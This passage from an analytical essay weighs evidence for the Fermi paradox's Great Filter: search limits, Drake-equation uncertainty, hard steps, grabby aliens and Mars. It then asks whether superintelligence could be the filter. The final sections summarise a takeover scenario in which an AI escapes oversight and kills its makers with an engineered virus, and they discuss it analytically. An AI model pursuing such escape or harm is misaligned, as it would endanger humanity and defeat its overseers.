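If expansion is slow, fewer starting points are close enough for colonists to have reached us, so the filter need not be as large. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* provides a model for estimating the difference, in which a galaxy fills up either because a civilisation inside it launches self-reproducing probes or because probes arrive from elsewhere. The first launches happen 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which gives other planets as much time as Earth has had. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 10¹⁷, had ever launched any. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough, or about one star in 10²⁰.

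So even at a tenth of the speed of light, the filter still has to be about 17 orders of magnitude. It would not be much smaller if we lived in a gap between expansions, because in the model ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of the universe instead of half. But travel between galaxies may be impossible, in which case the absence of visitors is evidence only about the 100 billion or so stars of the Milky Way, and accounts for about 11 orders of magnitude. Any further evidence has to come from looking at other galaxies.

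Civilisations might also be able to travel between stars but stop growing. According to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species, so the galaxy could contain civilisations that never filled it. But a civilisation can spread without growing quickly. The same paper estimates that settling the galaxy would take 1 to 100 million years, far less than the roughly 10-billion-year age of the galaxy's disc.

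The explanation must also apply to almost every civilisation. If a million civilisations had arisen in the Milky Way and 99.9 per cent gave up expansion, a thousand would still have spread. Hanson makes this objection to astronomers who expect advanced societies to become peaceful and lose interest in material growth. He argues that groups that keep reproducing will come to dominate, unless something like a strong world government prevents them.

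A limit on technology would explain an empty sky more reliably than a change of values, because it would apply to every civilisation whatever its values. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers a "mundane" explanation of this kind, in which civilisations have limited technology and therefore less reason to explore. If this explanation is right, the late filter mostly leaves civilisations alive but confined.

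### Hidden civilisations

In 1973 John Ball proposed the "zoo hypothesis", that other civilisations deliberately hide from us. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, considers this the most plausible explanation for the silence if civilisations are common, but does not find it convincing, because many independent civilisations would all have to follow the same rule. Hanson adds that the hiding civilisations would have to leave almost all visible matter alone and stop every renegade, since a single star's energy could power an intermittent radio signal that a species like ours could detect across the universe.

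Civilisations may also exist at different times. Suppose that one new civilisation arises in the Milky Way each year and lasts for a thousand years. Crawford calculates that only about a thousand would exist now, with the nearest probably several thousand light years away, so it would be unsurprising that radio searches have found nothing. But about ten billion civilisations would have arisen over the galaxy's history, and none seems to have taken over the Earth. Short lifetimes can explain this absence of colonists only if practically every civilisation dies or stops before it spreads.

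Crawford suggests looking for traces of this history in lunar soil. Spacefaring civilisations would produce large amounts of debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks of unusual alloys into interstellar space. Some might have drifted here even if their makers never visited and were trying to hide.

### How much of the sky astronomers have searched

Radio astronomers have examined only a tiny part of their search space. A signal could come from any direction, at any frequency and strength, and at any time. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites a 2010 estimate that, if the search space were the size of the Earth's oceans, astronomers had sampled between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres, depending on how long transmitters last. A new survey with the Allen Telescope Array in California will cover at most about 3 parts in 10²⁰ of the search space,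 according to *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026).

The limits on particular kinds of transmitter are more informative. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) covers more than 70,000 stars. Margot's team traced all of the roughly 100 million candidate signals to human activity. He concludes with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 6.3 in every 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter his search could detect. Such a transmitter would have to appear more than 2,000 times as powerful as the former Arecibo radar, the strongest on Earth, and point at us all the time. The limit still allows up to 63,000 of these transmitters per billion stars. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) models about 6.2 million stars that happened to be in another survey's field of view, and lowers the limit to about one star system in 100,000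 within some 8,000 light years.

Those searches look for signals in very narrow frequency bands. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looks instead for the broadband radio emission that a civilisation's everyday transmissions might produce. He finds no convincing case within about 330 light years. But for a typical star, a source would have to be about a million times as strong as Earth's present leakage for him to detect it. Even a civilisation that used about as much energy as a planet receives in sunlight would be about a thousand times too faint, if its leakage grew in proportion to its energy use. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) points out that a signal must also be passing Earth while somebody is looking. The radio searches therefore provide little evidence against civilisations like ours.

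Hanson's argument is about much larger projects, and searches for waste heat test it more directly. A swarm of solar collectors, often called a Dyson sphere, would absorb starlight and re-emit the energy, mostly as infrared light. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, fitted models of stars, dust and black holes to the light of 129 nearby galaxies. Adding such swarms to the models did not explain any galaxy's light better. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

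Larger surveys are less sensitive. Curtis and colleagues describe one that covered about 100,000 infrared sources but could rule out only swarms that captured more than 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight. Lacki searched about three million galaxies, but only for ones that were completely enclosed and very cold. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) limits the share of starlight captured to about 2 to 3 per cent for some 20,000 galaxies. But it leaves out galaxies with unusually strong infrared emission, and Curtis and colleagues point out that these could be the galaxies the search is meant to find.

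A search of about five million stars in the Milky Way found a handful of possible Dyson spheres. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) examines their excess infrared light and stresses that such signals are ambiguous. A companion paper, also called *Project Hephaistos* (2026), reports evidence that the position of the infrared light is shifted for most candidates, which suggests that the light may come from dusty background galaxies.

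At 100 billion stars per galaxy, the 129 galaxies contain about 10¹³ stars and the survey's 100,000 sources about 10¹⁶. Searches for waste heat therefore directly support a filter of roughly 13 to 16 orders of magnitude, and only for civilisations that use a large share of their galaxy's starlight. The case for 22 orders of magnitude relies on the absence of visitors and on the expectation that astronomers would have noticed anything more conspicuous. Relying on these is reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than a completed search.

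### Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on multiplying guesses

Even a filter of 13 orders of magnitude seems puzzling to anyone who expected the galaxy to be full of civilisations. That expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the number of stars formed each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets per system. Life starts on a fraction f_l of those planets, becomes intelligent on a fraction f_i of the planets with life, and becomes detectable in a fraction f_c of those cases. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

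People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying together a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this treats every guess as certain. Their example has nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for each, the chance of a civilisation per star is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw the nine factors at random from their ranges, more than 21 per cent of the resulting galaxies are empty.

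Both calculations have an average of 100 civilisations, but they give different chances of an empty galaxy. For a known N, that chance is about e^(−N). When N is uncertain, we have to average e^(−N) over its possible values instead of putting the average N into the formula. When several factors are all low, their product is tiny and the galaxy is probably empty. A few galaxies with very many civilisations keep the average at 100 even though others are empty.

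Sandberg and colleagues apply this to the Drake equation in two ways. They first mix and match published estimates, which gives a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then use their own ranges, including an enormous one for the origin of life, which give a mean of 27 million civilisations per galaxy but a median of only 0.32. The table shows the chance that we are alone under these ranges, before and after accounting for different kinds of silence.

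| Evidence | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide use of starlight in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Finding no signals from nearby stars changes the estimates very little, but accounting for the absence of settlers changes them a great deal. The estimate for the origin of life changes most, because it is the most uncertain. When Sandberg and colleagues account for the absence of settlers, their median for f_l, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises, drops from 0.64 to about 3 in 10³⁸. Their median for L, the length of time a civilization remains detectable, stays at about a million years. They conclude that the silence provides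 "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" is right to criticise point estimates, but its conclusion about extinction depends on how the calculation is set up. The settlement formula uses N divided by L, the rate at which civilisations arise, so the absence of settlers could not provide any evidence about L. A late filter would have to show up in f_c instead, which the paper allows to vary only between 1 in 100 and 1. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion could change if f_c turned out to be far more uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

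We have some reason to treat past and future steps differently. The origin of life may require a rare combination of molecules, and the odds against it can easily run to dozens of orders of magnitude. It is harder to think of a kind of war or accident that only one civilisation in ten billion would survive. But a physical barrier to travel could stop civilisations that reliably, so the narrow range for f_c needs more defence than they give it.

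The chance of an empty universe also depends on how uncertain one is about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues use a distribution for how often life starts that is centred on once per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This gives about a 33 per cent chance that life starts on fewer than one in 10²² habitable planets. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude, the chance would be about 1.4 per cent.

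However, using a narrower distribution is not necessarily more cautious. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) criticises an earlier calculation that gave 95 per cent confidence that life starts on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets. That calculation started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which almost rules out extremely small values before anyone looks at the evidence.

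Other critics question whether the factors are independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that strong enough correlations between the factors would affect the Great Filter argument. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects. Supporters of SIA object more fundamentally that our existence favours a crowded universe, so a large starting probability for an empty one needs correcting before anyone looks at the sky. Crawford still treats the silence as a paradox, but he also suspects that at least one of the biological steps is very improbable.

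### Three explanations and their starting probabilities

The dispute over rare life matters because it determines how strongly silence points to a late filter. The earlier example with three hypotheses shows this if we vary their starting probabilities. Let a be the probability that life rarely reaches our stage, b that it often does and usually expands, and c that it often does but almost always fails late. This time, we also allow some probability m that we would fail to notice an expansion. Then

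P(late failure | silence) = c / (a + m × b + c)

The table starts with a 10 per cent chance of late failure in each row and changes only how the rest is divided.

| Life is rare | Life is common and expands | Late failure at the start | Late failure after silence, if we could not miss an expansion | Late failure after silence, with a 1 in 10 chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
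| 1% | 89% | 10% | 91% | 50% |

A person who thought rare life fairly likely should double their probability of late failure, from 10 to 20 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues are close to this row, since they give a 38 per cent probability that we are alone in the observable universe. A person who was almost sure that life is common should go from 10 per cent to about 91, because the empty sky rules out their main theory, that life is common and expands visibly, and they had very little confidence in rare life. The second person's estimate also depends much more on the quality of the searches. If they think there is a 1 in 10 chance that we would miss an expansion, their probability of late failure drops to 50 per cent.

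In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) reason much like the second person. Under their most optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, they find that technological civilisations can last no more than about 5,000 years. They describe this as an upper bound rather than a prediction. Someone who doubts the optimistic assumptions can accept the calculation without expecting a short future.

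"Late failure" in the table includes confined survival, so 91 per cent is not the probability of extinction. It also requires nearly every civilisation to fail. If life were common and the transition permanently stopped nine civilisations out of ten, the remaining tenth would still expand and their works would be visible across the sky. An empty sky is therefore no evidence for a transition with that failure rate. It supports only a late filter that almost no civilisation gets through, and how strongly it does so depends on the prior probability that life is rare.

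## Estimating how much of the filter evolution has already passed

Biologists have only one example from which to judge how rarely life reaches our stage, and that example is biased. In 1983, Carter nevertheless drew a conclusion from it, using only the time evolution took.

### Carter's hard steps

The Sun can shine steadily for about ten billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter thought it odd that the time we took to appear was so similar to the Sun's lifetime, since nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with how fast a star burns its fuel. He considered three possibilities for how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers. If it needs much less time than the life of a star, we should probably have appeared when the Earth was young. If it needs about as long, the match is a coincidence, which he thought much less plausible. If it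 needs much longer, most planets never produce observers, but the few that do must produce them before their star fails, and will usually do so late. Carter chose the third and concluded that beings like us are rare.

He attributed the slowness to hard steps, such as the origin of the genetic code. Hanson uses an analogy with locks to explain the odd effect of these steps on timing. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The chance of opening all five in time is only about 1 in 10,000. The last column shows what happens in the rare successes.

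| Lock | Expected time with no deadline | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| Second | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| Third | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| Fourth | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Fifth | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left over | | 0.24 hours |

The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth but takes no longer to open. If the fifth lock's expected time were 10,000 hours, success would be about a hundred times rarer, and the times in the last column would hardly change.

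The reason is easiest to see when every step is hard. Suppose that n steps must happen in order, and that each has its own small, constant chance per year, λ₁ to λₙ. The chance of completing them all within a window of W years is approximately

P(all n steps within W) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Wⁿ / n!

The rates only multiply the whole expression, so they cancel when we consider only the planets that succeed. On those planets, every way of dividing the window between the n steps and the time left over is equally likely. The steps and the time left over therefore each average W/(n + 1) years.

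We can therefore use timing to help estimate the number of hard steps. Carter believed that Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years, so he estimated one or two. Climate models now suggest that complex life has only about a billion years left before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter raised his estimate. Hanson estimates seven to nine from the gaps between major changes in the fossil record, and infers that our ancestors passed at most one hard step in the last hundred million years.

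These estimates are loose because they rely on a single planet. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total, one hard step would give an 18 per cent chance that a billion years or less are left. Nine hard steps would still give a 16 per cent chance that a billion years or more are left.

We can learn almost nothing from timing about how hard the steps were, which we need to know to locate the filter. The next table assumes that there were five equally hard steps, that nothing else was difficult, and that every star has a planet that stays habitable for 5.5 billion years. It uses Hanson's estimate of 22 orders of magnitude for the whole filter.

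| Expected waiting time for each step | Chance that a planet completes all five | Orders of magnitude still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 55 billion years | 1 in 12 million | 15 |
| 550 billion years | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 10 |
| 5.5 trillion years | about 1 in 10¹⁷ | 5 |
| 55 trillion years | about 1 in 10²² | 0 |

The successful planets in all four rows would have nearly the same history, with a step about every 900 million years and about 900 million years left at the end. A geologist on one of them could not tell from the dates whether the filter was over or mostly still to come.

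### A Bayesian estimate of the difficulty

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, try to estimate the difficulty by adding a prior. They consider up to four steps: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells (the complex cells that make up animals and plants), sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each step, their prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of expected waiting times, from roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide to far longer than the age of the universe. They then calculate how well each combination of waiting times fits the fossil dates, allowing for the fact that we would not exist if any step had failed.

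The fossil dates are good evidence against fast steps. If a step took a billion years, its expected waiting time is very unlikely to be only 100 million years. But the dates can't rule out arbitrarily long expected waiting times, because the likelihood levels off instead of falling to zero as the steps get harder. In the four-step version, the prior gives an 18 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than 1 per cent chance of evolving in time. The dates cut this probability to 0.03 per cent, and raise the probability that the chance was below 1 in 10²⁴ from 29 to 89 per cent.

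The first of those results is more secure than the second. In the three-step version, keeping even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance of evolving requires assuming in advance that no step takes more than about 40 billion years on average. That is a strong assumption about events nobody understands. The second result is less secure because the probability that the chance was extremely small depends heavily on the longest waiting time the prior allows.

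The paper gives this limit as 10¹⁰ billion years, which doesn't match its results. With two steps, that limit would keep the chance of success above about 1 in 10¹⁹, but the published table assigns roughly a third of the probability to chances below 1 in 10²⁴. The calculation seems to have used a higher limit. A lower limit would give a smaller past filter from the same fossils.

The analysis is therefore a good argument against assuming that evolution to our stage is easy, but it doesn't show that the past filter is so large that none of the filter lies ahead of us.

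### Whether the environment set the pace

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), a group of earth scientists and astronomers, propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there were no hard steps at all. They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 840 million years and differ by a factor of only two or three. Mills and colleagues agree that this is roughly what Carter's model predicts, but they question the evidence that each step was improbable, which is mainly that it seems to have happened only once.

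An evolutionary step that happened several times could look unique if only one line of descendants survived. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and many biologists thought this had happened only once. They later found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today could have recognised it as a second case.

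The first success may also have prevented a second. Early photosynthesisers could have outcompeted any rivals that were still developing the same chemistry. By filling the air with oxygen, they destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began. Life might therefore start easily even though all living things on Earth share one origin.

If the steps were easy, something else must explain why they took so long. Mills and colleagues mainly point to oxygen. The air contained almost none for the first half of Earth's history, and the level settled near today's only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Humans therefore could not have lived on Earth during roughly the first 91 per cent of its history, however fast evolution had worked.

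Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a similar idea by assuming that two late steps, land vertebrates and then intelligence, were impossible until oxygen levels rose. This made both steps look faster, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still went to chances below 1 in a trillion. The test shows that oxygen does not rule out hard steps, but it gives no new reason to believe in them, since the prior already included very slow steps and no date could exclude them.

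They also argue that anyone who blames the environment must explain why its delays are about as long as the habitable life of the planet, which is Carter's coincidence again. Mills and colleagues reply that oxygen may build up much faster on some planets and much more slowly, or never, on others. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen may itself have been improbable. In that case there would still be a past filter, but it would be geological instead of biological.

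Future telescopes could help by examining the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If the environment determines how fast evolution proceeds, oxygen should be common on the older planets. If photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is a hard step, oxygen-rich air should be rare, though planets with simple life may be common.

Mills and colleagues say that the Great Filter depends on the hard-step model, but this is backwards, because the evidence for the filter is that we see no sign of other civilizations. If there are no hard steps, and intelligence routinely evolves on a planet around one star in a thousand, then we have passed only three of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude, and something later has to account for the other 19. Their theory would be encouraging for anyone hoping to find extraterrestrials but very discouraging about our own chances of spreading through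 space.

### The grabby aliens model

Hard steps also suggest that humanity appeared surprisingly early. Small red stars can last for trillions of years. If a planet stays habitable ten times as long as Earth, it is 10ⁿ times as likely to complete n hard steps, or a million times as likely if n = 6. So if the planets of red stars are habitable, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future.

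Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history by proposing a deadline for civilisations like ours to evolve. They suppose that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand fast, last a long time, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from evolving there. Grabby civilisations eventually fill the universe, so anyone who evolves independently and sees an empty sky must do so before then.

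The model has three parameters. The first is the power n, which makes grabby civilisations appear at a rate that rises steeply with time and is estimated from the number of hard steps in Earth's history. The second is a constant that determines how common they are. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that our date is typical of the dates when such civilisations begin. The third is the speed at which they expand. Our empty sky suggests that this speed is high, because we should see large patches of altered sky if they spread slowly. If they spread at close to the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, so few observers will ever see them coming.

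Each parameter can be estimated to within a factor of about four. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. With 100 billion stars in a galaxy, that is one grabby civilisation for every 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁸ stars. The filter is then smaller than 22 orders of magnitude, because some civilisations have already expanded in places whose light has not reached us, so the sky still looks empty.

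This is an estimate of how many civilisations expand, not of how many reach our stage. It would be the same if expansion were a thousand times less likely and a thousand times as many civilisations could attempt it. But for a given estimate, the more civilisations reach our stage, the smaller the fraction that expand. Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations must become grabby for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever been active in our galaxy. If the model is right, evidence of another civilisation in the Milky Way, past or present, would therefore be evidence of a severe late filter.

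The model relies on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines might spread without harvesting energy on a galactic scale. In that case, an empty-looking sky would be much weaker evidence that nothing is expanding and would no longer support a high expansion speed.

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model with eight uncertain parameters and reached the opposite conclusion. He used the self-sampling assumption, with a reference class of observers in civilisations that have not become grabby. On his main priors, he was about 85 per cent confident that there are no grabby civilisations in any region that a signal from Earth could ever reach.

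Cook objects that Hanson and his co-authors use two different reference classes. To estimate the number of hard steps, they compare us with civilisations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, which suggests roughly three to eight steps. To show that we are early, they compare us with all civilisations, including those around long-lived stars. If we use only the first class, we are not especially early, so there is little for a deadline to explain. If we use only the second, the date at which we appeared is evidence against the combination of many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets, which would make a civilisation like ours very unusual. A simpler explanation of our date is that the planets of red stars are not habitable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own model, which implies that those planets are at least 10,000 times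 less suitable for intelligent life than Earth is.

Hanson answered Cook's criticism in 2022. In the exchange, Cook accepted that the time Earth has left is not the only reason to expect several hard steps, and that he had been naive to leave other reasons, such as the apparent difficulty of particular steps, out of his prior. He still thought it a mistake to mix the two reference classes. In a simplified calculation, he compared a case with about 5,200 grabby civilisations, enough to impose a deadline, with a nearby case that had almost none. The case without a deadline explained our date about 10,000 times better.

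Cook seems to be right about the reference classes, but his conclusion is fragile too. If he assumes that long-lived planets can certainly support advanced life, his own calculation makes grabby civilisations within reach likely. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether planets of red stars are habitable, which astronomers may be able to find out.

### Life on Mars

Evidence about one of these steps, the origin of life, could come from Mars. In a 2008 essay, Bostrom explained why he hoped that space probes would find no life there. If life had started independently on two planets of the same star, its origin could hardly be the improbable step. The filter would have to be at another step, and some of the remaining candidates are in our future. Signs of more complex life would be worse news, because they would rule out more of the past steps. Hanson had made a similar argument after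 scientists claimed in 1996 to have found traces of microbes in a Martian meteorite.

The argument works only if Martian life began independently. Meteorite impacts can throw rocks from one planet to another, and living cells might survive the journey. Hanson points out that if life started on either planet and spread to the other, we would learn little from finding it on both. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars shares an ancestor with life on Earth. Martian life with a separate origin would rule out extremely long waiting times for the origin of life. An early fossil on Earth could do so only if life had appeared almost at once.

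The best-known recent candidate is a rock that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in July 2024, in an old river valley beside Jezero crater. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in September 2025 as a mudstone containing organic carbon, with small spots that appear rich in iron phosphate and iron sulphide. On Earth, microbes often produce these minerals when they feed on organic matter in mud, but chemical reactions without life can produce them too. Hurowitz and colleagues call the spots a "potential biosignature", meaning that they might have a biological origin and need more study. The drilled core is still on Mars, so scientists can't test it properly in a laboratory. Even if microbes made the spots, scientists would still have to find out whether those microbes were related to life on Earth.

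Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that most of the filter was the origin of life, a 60 per cent chance that it was some later step in evolution, and a 20 per cent chance that it is still ahead of us. Confirming that life had an independent origin elsewhere would rule out the first possibility and raise the last to 25 per cent. The rock found by Perseverance should have a smaller effect. If it raised this person's probability of independent Martian life from 5 to 20 per cent, their probability that most of the filter is ahead of us would rise only to about 21 per cent.

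The effect is also modest if the filter is spread over many steps. In Hanson's even spread, eleven steps each account for two orders of magnitude. If one of them turned out to be easy, the other ten would have to account for 2.2 each, and humanity's chance of passing its own step would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 160. If an animal fossil on Mars showed that five of the steps were easy, the chance would fall to about 1 in 4,600.

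Someone who thought the origin of life was the main reason the sky looks empty would have to change their mind much more. Suppose they gave a 70 per cent probability to the filter being the origin of life, 10 per cent to it being a later step in evolution, and 20 per cent to it still being ahead of us. Discovering microbes that arose independently on Mars would then raise their probability of a late filter to about 67 per cent.

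## Testing whether superintelligence could be the filter

If part of the filter lies ahead, the transition to superintelligence is an obvious candidate, because it may be close and any civilisation that builds computers may have to go through it. But the transition could be a serious danger and still not explain why we see no other civilisations. To explain that, it would have to strike before a civilisation expands visibly, stop nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage, and leave nothing behind that expands.

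### What a late filter has to do

A late filter has to act while a civilisation still occupies one planet or a few. Hanson expects that once a civilisation has spread too far for any single disaster to destroy it, only another expanding civilisation could stop it, because neighbouring colonies would resettle any that died. Superintelligence can easily meet this timing condition, since humanity will probably build it long before settling other stars.

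A filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, which is much harder than stopping some of them. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, points out that asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky and escape. Temporary collapses are poor candidates too, because a species that failed a thousand times before it succeeded could still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

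How reliable a late filter must be depends on how many civilisations have faced it, as with the filter as a whole. If only ten have, each could have had a 26 per cent chance of expanding visibly and there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none did. If a hundred million have, each one's chance could have been no more than 3 in 100 million for the same 5 per cent chance of silence.

The last condition applies to other species as well as to machines. *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) considers whether a disaster that killed every human would also prevent other primates from evolving human-level intelligence. Hanson thinks that evolving it from primates was probably not hard, since it appeared soon after human-sized brains. Complex life on Earth may have about a billion years left, which might be long enough for such intelligence to evolve again. A machine that outlived us could prevent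 this, but for superintelligence to be the filter, the machine itself must never expand either.

### Bostrom and Garrett on AI as a filter

Bostrom includes superintelligence with destructive goals in his list of possible late filters, alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and a permanent worldwide dictatorship. He thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. Superintelligence fits the first condition well, since a civilisation capable of interstellar travel would probably know how to build it. It is harder to tell whether superintelligence would almost always lead to disaster.

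Garrett (2024) makes a more detailed case in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, published in *Acta Astronautica*. He proposes that AI destroys almost all technical civilisations before they can establish themselves on several planets. The danger comes in two stages. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups use it in weapons, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys the civilisation and its machines. If the civilisation survives this stage, a superintelligence may escape oversight and come to see living beings as a nuisance because they use so much energy and space. It could then kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, since a superintelligence would gain little from a body that needs constant maintenance.

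Garrett argues that settling other planets would reduce the danger. If AI destroyed the population of one planet, people elsewhere could survive and learn from what went wrong. They could also test advanced AI at isolated outposts. But AI develops faster than space travel, because it depends mainly on data and computing power, while settlers must deal with limited energy and materials and the harshness of space. Garrett notes predictions that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. He expects other civilisations to face the same mismatch, so he estimates that a technical civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years.

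He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. He takes the astronomical factors to be about 0.1 in total and adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and technological ones, which gives

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

The Milky Way would then contain only one or two communicating civilisations at a time, and we should not be surprised that radio astronomers have found none.

However, the radio searches give us no reason to prefer such a short lifetime. Margot's limit on powerful transmitters, extended to the whole galaxy, allows about six million of them. By Garrett's formula, civilisations could then last 600 million years without contradicting that search.

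The same formula also implies that the filter would have to stop almost every civilisation. A rate of 0.01 civilisations a year over ten billion years gives 100 million civilisations in the Milky Way alone. If one in a million settled other planets before it built superintelligence, a hundred would have escaped Garrett's filter. Some might have had a second habitable world nearby, or governments that delayed AI for a few centuries. Garrett is pessimistic about regulation but still urges humanity to attempt it. If regulation has even a small chance of working here, it should have worked for some of the other civilisations.

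Other planets are also a doubtful refuge from a superintelligence. A settlement on Mars might survive a nuclear war on Earth, but a machine trying to kill everyone could travel to Mars more easily than people could.

### Grace's objection that the machines would expand

Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy. He treats the absence of any sign of them as further evidence for a filter. But that absence is also a problem for the second stage of his mechanism. A nuclear war might destroy the machines along with their makers, but a superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus would survive. Garrett does not explain why it would disappear or fail to spread.

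Katja Grace had raised the general objection in 2010. According to *Beware future filters*, she pointed out that a powerful hostile AI cannot be part of the late filter if it would make a visible mark on the universe, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". She was referring to a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. Hanson applies the same reasoning to descendants whose values differ from ours and to rapidly spreading clouds of self-copying nanomachines. In *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space* (2014), he again argues that if machines took over, they would presumably spread through the cosmos in our place and leave traces.

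Bostrom gives good reasons to agree with Grace, although he lists AI as a possible filter. He expects any civilisation that settles the galaxy to use self-copying probes controlled by AI. He also argues that advanced civilisations have an obvious motive to leave home, because most resources are in space. A machine would have the same motive if it could use more matter or energy to pursue its goals, whatever had happened to its makers.

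Grace's objection does not show that superintelligence is safe. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", gives an example in which a planet has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of getting through the creation of superintelligence. The sky would look empty because intelligent life would almost never arise, but any civilisation that reached the transition would still have a 90 per cent chance of failing.

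### Why silence does not favour safe machines

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another forum post, infers from the silence that the risk from AI is low. A commenter asks whether an AI that destroyed its makers would be more likely to expand than makers who survived. This is the right question, because the silence can be evidence against AIs replacing their makers in particular only if such AIs would be easier to see than surviving makers.

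Let h be the chance that a civilisation survives the transition and expands, which for us would be human-led expansion, and let r be the chance of replacement. Let N be the number of other civilisations that reached the transition near enough and early enough for us to see any expansion. If we would notice every expansion, and the outcomes are independent, then

P(silence) = (1 − h − r)^N

The probability of silence depends only on the sum of h and r, so observing silence cannot change the odds between two theories that agree on the sum but divide it differently.

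If we might miss some expansions, let v_h and v_r be the chances that we would notice each kind. The formula becomes

P(silence) = (1 − v_h × h − v_r × r)^N

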